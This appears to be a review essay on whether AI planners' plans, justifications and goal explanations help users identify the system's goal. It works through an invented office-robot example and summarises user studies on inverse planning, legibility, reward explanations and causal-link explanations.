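# Do an AI's plans and justifications help users understand its goals?

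## Plans, goals and what it means to understand them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs to find sequences of actions that lead from a present situation to a goal. Typical problems include delivering goods, running lifts and organising manufacturing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write plans as well, and can carry them out through other software. A person who works with a planning system sees the actions it proposes, often with a brief comment, and may want to know what goal they serve. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people, have designed many kinds of explanation to accompany plans. It is less clear how often these explanations help readers identify the system's goal, partly because "plan", "goal" and "understand" each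 have several meanings.

### Planning problems and plans

In an invented example, an office robot has to bring a parcel from the mail room to Room 12 and can take either of two corridors. Only the left corridor passes an advertising screen. The user waiting for the parcel wonders whether the robot aims only to deliver it quickly or also to pass the screen.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a planning problem by five ingredients:

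- facts, each true or false at a given moment ("the robot is in the mail room", "the robot has passed the screen");
- actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false);
- a starting state;
- a goal, usually a set of facts that must hold at the end;
- a cost for each action.

If a state *s* is the set of facts that are true at that moment, an action *a* changes it by simple bookkeeping:

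s′ = (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a)

Applying an action to a state removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true. "Take the left corridor" has the precondition that the robot is in the mail room. It deletes that fact and adds two others, "the robot is at Room 12" and "the robot has passed the screen". A plan is a sequence of actions, such as *load the parcel, take the left corridor, hand over the parcel*. It is valid if its last state contains the goal facts, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost. If the goal is only that the parcel is in Room 12 and the cost is travel time, both corridors give valid plans and the quicker one is optimal.

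The formalism shows why the user's question is hard. The left-corridor plan makes both "parcel in Room 12" and "passed the screen" true, and the list of actions is the same whether the second fact is part of the goal or a by-product. An interest in the screen also doesn't have to appear among the goal facts. A designer could leave those unchanged and subtract a few seconds from the counted cost of the left corridor. The robot would then go left whenever the detour was small, even though its goal in the narrow sense is only about the parcel. So anyone who wants to know what the robot's choices aim at also needs to know the costs, including how the robot trades one aim against another.

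Classical planners, which are programs written specifically for planning, usually read problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A sound planner is guaranteed to return only valid plans, and a complete one is guaranteed to find a plan whenever a plan exists. Language models offer neither guarantee, but the best of them no longer plan badly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave both kinds of system the same PDDL files and counted only the language-model plans that passed a validator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, and the strongest classical planner solved 234.

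For a user who wants to know the goal, the bigger difference is where to find it. A classical planner works from goal facts and costs that somebody wrote in a file, so anyone with the file can look them up. A language-model agent (a language model that acts by operating other software) commonly writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary prose, without declared preconditions, effects or costs. A validator cannot check such a list as it stands, and no file records how the agent weighs competing aims. The user has to infer the goal from the instruction that set the task, the written plan and what the agent then does.

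### Four things called "the goal"

The *stated goal* is what the system announces, such as "Deliver the parcel to Room 12." The *objective its choices serve* is what the robot actually pursues across different situations, including how many seconds of delay it accepts for the sake of the screen. "Goal" on its own means this objective. A *subgoal* is what one part of the plan aims to achieve, such as getting to the end of the corridor. The *designer's goal* is what the people who built the robot or its surroundings want its behaviour to achieve, perhaps getting more people to look at the advertisements.

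The robot's behavior can easily serve a goal that isn't its own. Suppose the robot's only objective is speed and the left corridor is quicker. An advertiser who knows this can hang the screen there, and the robot will pass it even though its objective doesn't include advertising. A user who asks whether the robot is trying to pass the screen should be told that it isn't, but the answer is yes if they ask whether somebody wants it to.

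Users can also mistake a true answer about an agent's subgoal for an answer about its overall goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a grid world in which a soldier guards a villager against skeletons. The soldier's next action is to step north, its subgoal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its overall goal is to protect the villager. They know of no objective method for establishing an agent's "true" subgoal, and suggest that researchers may have to label subgoals by hand.

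Objectives also take different forms. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) list goal states, reward functions (scores that an agent tries to accumulate over time) and goals that constrain the whole course of events. "Pass the screen on the way" is an example of the last kind. They warn that it can be hard even to communicate what a solution is meant to accomplish.

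A written goal may cover only part of what a user wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models a robot's problem file that contained only some of a person's goals and asked for the missing ones. Such gaps matter in practice because, as Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, people can correct a robot's picture of what they want more efficiently if they can see where it is wrong.

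### One plan, three messages

Suppose the robot chooses the left corridor and the user's phone shows one of these invented messages.

| Format | Message |
|---|---|
| Plan display | "Load parcel. Take left corridor. Hand over at Room 12." |
| Plan with justification | "Load parcel. Take left corridor. Hand over at Room 12. The left corridor is the quicker route to Room 12 at this hour." |
| Plan with fixed explanation | "Load parcel. Take left corridor. Hand over at Room 12. This is the route that the planning system selected." |

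A plan display shows only the robot's actions. What the user can infer from them depends on how likely a delivery-only robot and a screen-seeking robot each were to go left. The justification adds a claim that the user could check with a stopwatch. If the claim is true, it shows that the left corridor suits quick delivery, but a robot that also sought the screen could truthfully display the same sentence. The fixed explanation would appear word for word under a right-corridor plan too. Experimenters call such an explanation "placebic" because it has the form of an explanation but adds no information.

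None of the messages describes the computation that produced the route. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes explanations of the planning algorithm from explanations that use the problem description to show why the plan is a good solution.

### Felt and tested understanding

*Felt understanding* is a person's own rating of how well they understand, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. *Tested understanding* is what they can show by naming the goal, or by using their knowledge of it to get something right that they could otherwise only guess.

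The simplest test is to have people state the goal in their own words or pick it from a list. A harder test is to have them identify the goal's components and rank them. Sanneman and Shah propose scoring this by dividing the number of parts shared by the person's answer and the true answer by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. Suppose the office robot weighs speed and the screen, and weighs speed more. The true answer then has three parts, which are speed, the screen, and the ranking of the two. A user who answers "speed" has one of the three and scores 0.33. Answering "speed and battery life" lowers the score to 0.25, because the wrong guess raises the total to four.

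Other tests use the robot's behaviour. The experimenter changes the layout, perhaps by moving the screen to the right corridor, and asks which way the robot will go. Or the user sees several routes and picks out the one that serves a different goal. Sanneman and Shah suggest two related tests, in which people either choose the best of several courses of action by the robot's standards or demonstrate the best one themselves. They score a demonstration by dividing its reward by the highest attainable reward, so a route worth 8 when the best is worth 10 scores 0.8.

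The tests measure slightly different things. Someone who has noticed that the robot always turns left can predict its next turn without knowing why, and Gyevnar and Towers caution that next-action questions may be easy to guess and reveal little about long tasks. A person may also know every component and weight and still fail to work out which route they produce. A new layout is a better test of whether someone understands the goal when the rival goals would lead to different routes. If speed and the screen are both reasons to go left, a correct prediction is little evidence that the person knows which one the robot is pursuing.

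Researchers can measure both kinds of understanding in the same people. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants watched a robot's demonstrations, predicted its behaviour in new environments, and separately rated how informative the demonstrations were and how confident they felt. The clearest evidence that the two kinds can differ when people judge an agent's goals comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' decisions and picked each agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

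In a study by Towers and colleagues, participants picked the agent's goal correctly 53.0% of the time when they saw a video of the agent in a similar moment from its training. When they read a sentence describing its next action, they were right 28.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Yet they rated the two explanations almost equally helpful for understanding the goal, with averages of 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the sentence. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 48 of their answers based on the sentence, but only 20.8% of those were right. Each person answered just four questions per type of explanation, and some reported confusion about the task. The researchers also treated the reward used in training as the agent's goal, although the agents sometimes played poorly by that standard.

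*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people rate their own understanding lower once they have to apply it. Psychologists call the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Why trust, satisfaction and performance are other measures

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) separates studies that test whether people can simulate a model's behaviour from studies of error detection, decision accuracy and appropriate trust. An explanation can help with one of these without helping with another.

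Sreedharan and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. The parcel's recipient may trust the robot completely while knowing nothing about the screen, and learning about the screen might well reduce that trust. A rise in trust is therefore not evidence of better knowledge. Reliance on an AI can also be misplaced. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were incorrect.

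In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US pension, with informative explanations, placebic ones (which contain no useful information) or none. Participants rated the informative and placebic explanations as equally satisfying. On a later test without help, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebic group. It also made smaller errors than the group without explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The informative group earned higher accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. The test measured knowledge of pensions, not knowledge of an agent's goal.

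Task performance tells us even less about whether a user understands an AI's goals. The robot can deliver the parcel to Room 12 whether or not the recipient has worked out what it was doing in the left corridor. Gyevnar and Towers make the general point that a team can complete its task without any explanation.

### A comparison with 286 participants

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 286 people to receive one of seven types of explanation or none, and took both objective and subjective measures. The explanations included decision trees, similar past cases, tables of probabilities, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the answer to be different.

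Each participant read fourteen short scenarios about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question on each, with a suggestion from a virtual agent. In five scenarios, the researchers made the agent suggest a wrong answer and give an explanation supporting it, which let them count how often people followed bad advice. Their objective measures were accuracy, completion time and compliance with the agent's suggestions. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires on trust, the agent's social qualities and how explainable they had found it, the last of which had thirty items.

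Explainability ratings differed by condition, averaging 177 out of 210 for counterfactual explanations, 158 for no explanation and 145 for probability tables. Accuracy, completion time, compliance and trust did not differ significantly. With roughly 36 people per condition, the study could have missed small effects, but a researcher who had collected only the explainability ratings would have concluded that counterfactual explanations worked best, which the accuracy scores do not show.

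People who gave higher explainability ratings trusted the agent more (a rank correlation of 0.56) and scored slightly better (0.15). Silva and colleagues conclude in their discussion that explainability improves performance, but the correlation doesn't establish this. People who found the questions easy may have felt that they understood the agent, and the randomly assigned explanations produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

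Many of the thirty items are about whether people feel they understood the agent. One reads "I understood the agent's reasoning." Another has people judge whether they could repeat the agent's steps, but the researchers never asked them to try. The agent had little reasoning to understand, because the researchers had written the explanations by hand. They also told participants that a different agent was answering each question, so participants had no single agent whose goal they could learn.

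## What a plan reveals when it is shown without reasons

A user who sees only a robot's plan, "Load parcel. Take left corridor. Hand over at Room 12.", can still learn something about its goal by asking which goals would lead it to choose these actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation and compared the results with people's judgments. They call it inverse planning because the observer reasons from actions to a goal, the reverse of what a planner does.

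### Working back from the plan to the goal

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | plan) ∝ P(plan | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the user thought the goal was before seeing the plan, and P(plan | goal) is how likely a system with that goal is to choose the plan. To get the updated probability, P(goal | plan), the user multiplies the two for each goal under consideration, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

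The term P(plan | goal) needs some assumption about how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the cheapest option but sometimes doesn't. Applied to a whole plan, this gives:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the plan under that goal)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the shortest plan. If β is high, it nearly always does, and if β is zero, it picks at random. Baker and colleagues apply the rule to one movement at a time, but for the office robot, applying it to the whole route is easier. With β = 1, each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

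Suppose the user starts with a probability of 0.8 that the robot's goal is "deliver fast" and 0.2 that it is "deliver and pass the screen". Under the second goal, missing the screen is as bad as walking three more steps. Both corridors take 10 steps. A robot that only wants speed has no reason to prefer either, so it goes left half the time. For a screen-seeking robot the left corridor costs 10 and the right one 13, so it goes left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. When the user sees "left", the calculation is:

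P(screen | left) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

Fast delivery is still about twice as probable as the alternative. The table shows what happens if the left corridor is shorter or longer than the right one, which always takes 10 steps.

| Steps on the left | Chance of going left if the goal is speed | Chance of going left if the goal includes the screen | Probability of the screen goal after "left" |
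|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Going left is much stronger evidence that a robot is seeking the screen when the left corridor takes 12 steps than when it takes 8, even though a screen-seeking robot is less likely to go left at 12. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a screen-seeking robot is to go left than a speed-only robot. It is only 1.1 times as likely at 8 steps, but about 6 times as likely at 12. So a plan is informative about a goal when it would serve the rival goal badly. The same reasoning applies if the robot goes right. If the corridors were equally long, going right would cut the probability of the screen goal from 0.20 to 0.02, since a screen-seeking robot would rarely skip the screen when doing so saved no steps.

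People make such inferences without doing the arithmetic. In the first of three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the destinations. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. When the dot moved around a solid wall, they gave A and B similar ratings, because that was the shortest way to both. In another version, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. If the dot moved past the gap, participants rated B as less likely well before the dot had cleared the wall.

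The version of the model that best matched these ratings allowed the agent to change its goal along the way. A simpler version, in which the agent has one fixed destination, could explain a detour only as noise. A third version allowed for a subgoal on the way to the destination, and a user would need to do the same to interpret the robot's longer route as a visit to the screen. The inference was easier in one respect for the participants, because the display showed them all the candidate destinations, whereas the person waiting for the parcel has to think of the screen unprompted.

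### What the actions leave open

Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem "ill-posed", meaning that the observed actions don't determine a single answer. The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. Researchers call the reward non-identifiable if several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. The car will keep to its lane at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger can't learn the weighting from the drive.

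The office robot's route is ambiguous in several ways. One is that different goals may lead to the same plan. Suppose the user splits the 0.2 evenly between "pass the screen" and "avoid the crowd in the right corridor", each worth three steps to the robot. After a 12-step trip on the left, each has a probability of 0.30. More such trips would make pure speed less and less likely, but would never favour one of the other two explanations over the other. To distinguish them, the user would have to see which route the robot takes when the right corridor is empty.

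The plan also reveals little about the robot's weights. A robot that always takes the route that best fits its weights will accept a two-step detour whether the screen is worth three steps to it or thirty. The detour shows only that the screen is worth at least two steps. A user who wants to know how late the parcel might be on a bad day needs to see what the robot does when the detour is much longer.

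Repetition can also mislead users. If the corridors are equally long and a speed-only robot would choose at random each time, five left turns in a row raise the probability of the screen goal to 0.86. But many programs break ties in a fixed way, for example by taking the first route in a list. If this robot does so, the user learns nothing more from the second to fifth trips. Similar ambiguity may partly explain why participants in Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman study were near chance when they read only the agent's next action. A single move in that maze can serve both the goal of eating dots and the goal of surviving.

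So far the user has known how many steps each corridor takes. If the left corridor takes 12 steps but the user believes it takes 10, they will put the probability at 0.32 instead of 0.61. The opposite mistake is worse for the robot's reputation. If a cleaner has blocked the right corridor, the left is now the quickest way. A user who doesn't know this and still thinks the left corridor is two steps longer will conclude that the robot is probably interested in the screen, when it is only trying to be quick.

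The user's opinion of the robot's competence matters just as much. Suppose the corridor is 12 steps long, and two users see the same plan and start with the same prior. A user who thinks the robot is very reliable (β = 2) should raise the probability of the screen goal to 0.92, while one who thinks it moves almost at random (β = 0.1) should raise it only to 0.23. All these figures also assume that the robot carries out the plan it displays, which isn't guaranteed for a language-model agent.

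### Choosing what to show

A designer can make the goal easier to infer by changing how the robot moves. Anca Dragan and colleagues, whose work Sanneman and Shah mention, call a trajectory legible if it helps an observer infer the robot's goal. Legible movement can be less efficient. In the maze with the solid wall, the shortest paths to A and B were the same until the end of the wall, so for most of the trip observers couldn't tell which goal an efficient agent was heading for. An agent heading for A could have veered towards A earlier, though its path would have been slightly longer. Observers would then have had evidence against B, because veering towards A would have been wasteful for an agent heading for B.

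Legible motion of this kind mainly helps people tell destinations apart. If the robot turns early towards Room 12, people in the corridor can see that it isn't going to Room 14, but not whether its goals involve the screen. The early turn also takes extra steps, which the person waiting for the parcel may prefer the robot to save.

A written plan can be made clearer at no such cost, by changing the order in which the user reads the actions. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, start from a set of goals that the user considers possible and the plans that would serve them. They then choose the action, or combination of actions, with the highest score on this measure:

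log P(actions | the robot's plan) − log (average of P(actions | plan) over the plans the user considers possible)

The second term penalises actions that appear in many plans, so "I will navigate to the central corridor" scores badly if the robot would begin that way whatever it was doing. "I will grab a red circle" scores well if few other plans include it.

In a test of the method, ten people each worked through twelve scenarios in a simulated warehouse, where a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read the robot's planned actions one by one, and after each they picked its goal from three options or said they didn't know. The plans averaged 9.14 actions. With the informative order, participants reached a hit rate of 0.85 after about 20% of the plan, or roughly two actions. To do as well, they needed half the plan when the actions came in reverse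 order, and almost the whole plan when they came in the order the robot would carry them out. The differences in how early people first answered correctly were statistically significant (p = 0.0014 against plan order and p = 0.04 against reverse order).

This is good evidence that people can identify a goal from a bare list of actions, though the sample was small and the goals were of a kind that made this easy. Each goal was a set of end results, and the informative order began with the actions that produced those results, so the user had practically read the goal after two or three lines. The same method would put "Hand over at Room 12" at the top of the office robot's display. That is the most useful line for someone who doesn't know where the parcel is going, but it doesn't help someone who wonders about the screen.

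When a system's goal is a weighted sum of several quantities, a designer can help people infer the weights by choosing the situations in which they see the system act. Huang and colleagues did this with a simulated self-driving car whose objective combined five quantities, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turned. Their algorithm searched 21,216 highway situations for the ones in which the car's behaviour would bring an observer's estimate of the weights closest to the correct values.

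To do this, the algorithm needs a model of the observer. An observer who reasoned perfectly would reject every set of weights under which the path shown was not exactly optimal, and one example was enough for such an observer. Huang and colleagues suspected that people are less exact, so they tried several more forgiving models. In the one that worked best, the observer rejects a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

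After watching the examples, participants picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted against them if they were wrong. The analysis included the 161 people who passed an attention check. Participants who saw the examples chosen with the best forgiving model did significantly better than those who saw the perfect reasoner's single example (p = 0.025). The number of examples shown was itself almost uncorrelated with performance (0.03).

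The selected examples gave better results than eight random ones, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues examined the errors and found that people overgeneralised. Participants who had seen the car merge only in front of another car tended to expect it to do so every time. On tests where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers then made sure that the examples covered both strategies in each type of situation, and this version did better than the random examples (p = 0.049). That result would not be significant after correcting for the several comparisons they made, so the benefit of choosing examples well is plausible but not firmly established.

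The overgeneralisation is the more instructive finding. Someone who watches the office robot take the left corridor every morning may learn only that it goes left. To learn how much the screen is worth to the robot, they would have to see it accept a short detour and refuse a long one. If it accepts two extra steps but refuses five, the screen is worth between two and five steps to it.

### Showing behaviour or stating the objective

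The designer could also tell the user directly that the robot counts missing the screen as three extra steps. Sanneman and Shah had proposed tests for comparing such statements with demonstrations of behaviour, and they carried out the comparison in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They gave people different types of explanation of a robot's reward function, varied the number of features in the function, and measured how well people understood it and how heavy they found the workload.

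Stating the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex reward functions. As the number of features grew, people understood less and reported more workload. Workload was also higher when people were given full or nearly full information about the reward. After direct statements, the most effective explanations were abstractions, which summarise the reward in fewer terms. For a delivery robot, an abstraction might replace separate weights for distance from walls, doors and people with a single weight for "safety". In the more complex settings, participants also reported lower workload and gave better ratings when shown abstractions.

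An abstraction saves effort by leaving things out, so the choice of what to omit matters. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) relates workload to an explanation's complexity, and understanding to its "distortion", a measure of how well someone can predict the original concept from the abstraction. If the robot's only summary is "safety", a user can't tell from it how close the robot will pass to a person. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found the same trade-off between complete information and workload across a series of experiments, and concluded that designers have to choose abstractions to suit the domain, context and user.

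Sanneman also used statistical analysis to examine what the tests of understanding have in common, and found two components. Feature alignment is how closely a person's list of features and weights matches the agent's, and policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person derives from a reward function matches the agent's behaviour. The two can differ, as when someone knows the office robot's weights but can't work out its route.

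Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) found a similar split in a laboratory study with 124 people, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map each turn. The agent earned points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The participants, none of whom had studied AI, watched 14 decisions and predicted before each one which object the agent would attack.

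The researchers assigned participants to four groups:

- The control group saw only the agent's actions, the consequences and the score.
- The rewards group also saw bars that split the agent's expected future score for each possible action into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or for damage to a friendly one.
- The saliency group saw maps that highlighted the parts of the game to which the agent's estimates were most sensitive.
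- The fourth group saw both the bars and the maps.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar difference with maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The rubric covered more than the agent's goal, but one item was whether people noticed that the agent was trying to maximise its long-term score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 were in the two groups with reward bars. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even where it had no reason to expect them, and all eight had seen the bars.

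The control group had a fair chance to work out the objective themselves. They could see, for instance, that the agent gained 21 points for damaging one target and another 100 for destroying it. They still gave poorer descriptions, which suggests that people benefit from seeing an objective's components laid out, even when they could in principle get the same information from the agent's behaviour and its results.

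No group's predictions improved over the session, and which group predicted best depended on the situation. In two of the 14 decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than random guessing. In another, 77% of participants wrongly expected it to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly unit. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen the reward bars. On three decisions, however, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. One control participant correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with more information tried to use all of it at once. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

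"Attack the weakest enemy" correctly predicted what the agent did in that case, but it wasn't the agent's goal. So the control group's good results on some decisions don't show that they understood the objective, and their poorer written descriptions suggest that many of them didn't. The reward bars helped people describe the agent's goal but didn't reliably help them predict its next action. A designer who wants users to be able to do both will probably have to state the objective and show some well-chosen behaviour, keeping each short enough to use.

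### When another program infers the goal

A program called a goal recogniser can do the inverse planning for users by estimating the probability of each possible goal from an agent's actions. In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) studied whether people accept such an estimate when the evidence is against it.

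In their scenarios, three planetary rovers carried out one of six missions. Each mission required rock or soil samples from particular locations, and participants could see these requirements, what each rover could do, and the nine to eleven actions observed so far. They rated the likelihood of each mission from 1 to 7, first on their own, then after seeing the program's estimate, and again after reading an explanation. The researchers designed each scenario so that two missions fitted the observed actions equally well, and counted both as correct. The two missions the program ranked as most likely were both correct in one scenario and both wrong in another, while in a third only one was correct.

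An "impact" explanation listed the favourites and the observations that had most raised their probability. A "critique" added any evidence against them. In one scenario, the program rated missions 2 and 6 most likely, but a rover had just driven to location 3. According to the critique, this trip helped with soil samples that neither mission required, and every observed action made sense under missions 1 and 4. As with the two corridors, the reasoning is that the trip would have been wasted effort if the mission were 2 or 6.

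The analysis covered 141 people. Critiques helped when the program was already right, which is odd, because in that case they added only a sentence confirming that all the observations fitted. Among participants who saw only critiques, the average rating of the correct missions rose from 5.09 to 5.56. When the program's top two missions were both wrong, the correct missions' average rating stayed at 4.23 after the critique. In a second group, who read an impact explanation before the critique, it went from 4.61 to 4.79, which was not a significant change. Critiques also did not significantly lower the ratings of wrong missions.

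Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues conclude from this that users stick with the program's prediction even when a critique exposes its flaws. The data support a more cautious conclusion. The researchers found no change, but with 46 to 48 people in each group they could have missed a modest one, and an average of 4.23 on a seven-point scale hardly suggests firm belief. They themselves suggest that the critiques may not have been critical enough, or that the paid online participants may not have been engaged enough. It does seem clear that showing people a correct argument about which goal the actions fit did not noticeably improve their judgment in the one scenario where they most needed it.

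Participants who saw both kinds of explanation side by side still rated the critique higher on five of six attributes, including how well it helped them assess the likelihood of each mission and judge when to trust the program.

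## Justifying a step by the goal it serves

A designer can also state the purpose of each step in a plan. The office robot's display might read "I load the parcel so that I can hand it over, which puts it in Room 12." Planning programs can write such sentences automatically because the problem description records what each action needs and what it changes. How much a user learns about the goal depends on how much of the chain from the step to the goal the sentence includes, and on whether the step serves more than one purpose.

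### Following the links in a plan

Most programs that write such reasons start from causal links. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, define a causal link as a triple (A, e, B) in which action A makes the fact e true, action B has e as a precondition, and no action between them makes e false. If e was already true at the start, "Start" takes the place of A. If e is one of the goal facts, "Goal" takes the place of B.

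The office robot can load its parcel only in the mail room, and afterwards it is holding the parcel. The left corridor then takes it to Room 12. To hand over the parcel, the robot must be at Room 12 and holding it, and the parcel is then in Room 12. A program finds the links by starting from the goal and searching backwards through the plan for the nearest action that made it true. It then does the same for that action's preconditions:

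1. The handover achieves the goal: (hand over, parcel in Room 12, Goal).
2. The handover needs the robot at Room 12, and the corridor gets it there: (take left corridor, at Room 12, hand over).
3. The handover also needs the parcel in the robot's grip: (load parcel, holding parcel, hand over).
4. Loading and taking the corridor both need the robot in the mail room, where it started: (Start, in mail room, load parcel) and (Start, in mail room, take left corridor).

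The program turns each link into a sentence like "The robot does A to achieve e, which makes B possible." The loading step becomes "The robot loads the parcel to be holding it, which makes the handover possible." Only the handover has a link to Goal, so only its sentence names the final goal. To connect any other step to the final goal, the program has to join several links. Lindner and Olz give the example of someone who turns on a coffee machine so that it is running, which lets them press the "brew" button and get coffee. Omitting the middle of the chain gives the natural summary "I turn on the machine to have coffee."

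This shortcut can produce badly wrong explanations. Suppose a robot has to serve a cola and also make sure there is cola in the fridge, which holds only one. It serves the cola, which empties the fridge, and then puts in a new one. Refilling requires an empty fridge, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. A program that treats every link as a purpose will report that the robot served the cola in order to refill the fridge, and a user who believed this would mistake a side effect for the robot's aim. If the program skips the middle of the chain, it will even report that serving cola achieves the goal of having cola in the fridge.

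Preferring links that lead directly to a goal fact avoids this only in some cases. It works if "cola served" is part of the goal, but not if the robot's goal is to get paid for serving it, because then serving has no direct link to the goal. Lindner and Olz instead ask what the robot would have had to do if the fact linking two steps had been false. If there had still been cola in the fridge after serving, the robot could have skipped the refill. The empty fridge made refilling *necessary*, and they call such a fact a "demander". A precondition that only makes a later step *possible* is a "proper enabler". With this distinction, a program can report that serving the cola left the fridge empty, which required a refill.

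The same test finds reasons that causal links leave out. For example, a robot might pass too close to someone and then apologise. It could have apologised anyway, so the near miss isn't a precondition for the apology, and no causal link connects the two. But the apology would have been unnecessary without the near miss.

Causal links contain facts but not costs, so they may also fail to show a user whether the screen affects the robot's route. If "passed the screen" is one of the goal facts, the left corridor has a second link, (take left corridor, passed the screen, Goal), and a program that lists every link will show it. If the designer instead lowered the counted cost of the left corridor, the screen won't appear in any link to the goal, even if it determines the robot's route every day.

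### Subgoals, beliefs, desires and values

*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) explains each action by naming the part of the task it contributes to. In the paper's cooking game, the player has to deliver several meals, and "Chop the tomato" becomes "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." The designer lists the subgoals, which in this game are the meals. The program works out which meal each action belongs to and fills in a template.

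A subgoal explanation often goes further than a causal-link explanation. When the chef has to walk to the ingredient station, the causal-link explanation gives moving the tomato as the reason, while the subgoal explanation gives the pasta meal. But the pasta meal is only part of the planner's goal, which is to deliver all the meals with as little total delay as possible, and neither explanation mentions delay.

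Other designs imitate the way people explain each other's behaviour, by citing what someone believed or wanted. Some robots have explicit beliefs and goals in their software, called a belief-desire-intention architecture, and can build explanations from them. Kopecka, Such and Luck's *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* describes a household robot that has prepared a meal. Its belief explanation is "It was close to a usual mealtime." A goal explanation would give the purpose of the meal. The robot's goals form a tree with "To meet the user's need" at the top, so a designer has to decide how far up the tree an explanation should go. The top goal applies to everything the robot does, so citing it would tell the user almost nothing.

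A belief explanation doesn't state the goal, so the user has to infer it. Kopecka and colleagues draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues that goals are relatively easy to infer from actions because people in the same situation usually want similar things. That assumption is reasonable for someone cooking at dinner time but less safe for a robot, whose designer may have given it a goal that no person in its place would have.

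Designers can also explain a choice by the agent's values, the priorities it uses to decide between outcomes. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) does something close to this with ranked rules. A simulated robot goes shopping for a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave the shop with everything the user wants, and a more important rule forbids it from leaving with anything it hasn't bought. It buys the glasses, and if the user asks why it didn't bring both, it answers that taking an item without paying would be worse than leaving the watch behind.

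The table applies each kind of explanation to the office robot, with invented wording.

| Explanation | Example | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Single causal link | "I load the parcel so that I can hand it over." | A later step |
| Chain of links | "I load the parcel so that I can hand it over, which puts it in Room 12." | A final goal |
| Subgoal | "I load the parcel for the Room 12 delivery." | One part of the task |
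| Belief | "A parcel for Room 12 has arrived." | No goal |
| Desire | "I want the parcel to reach Room 12." | A goal at whatever level the designer chose |
| Value | "Being on time matters more to me than passing the screen." | The ranking of two aims |

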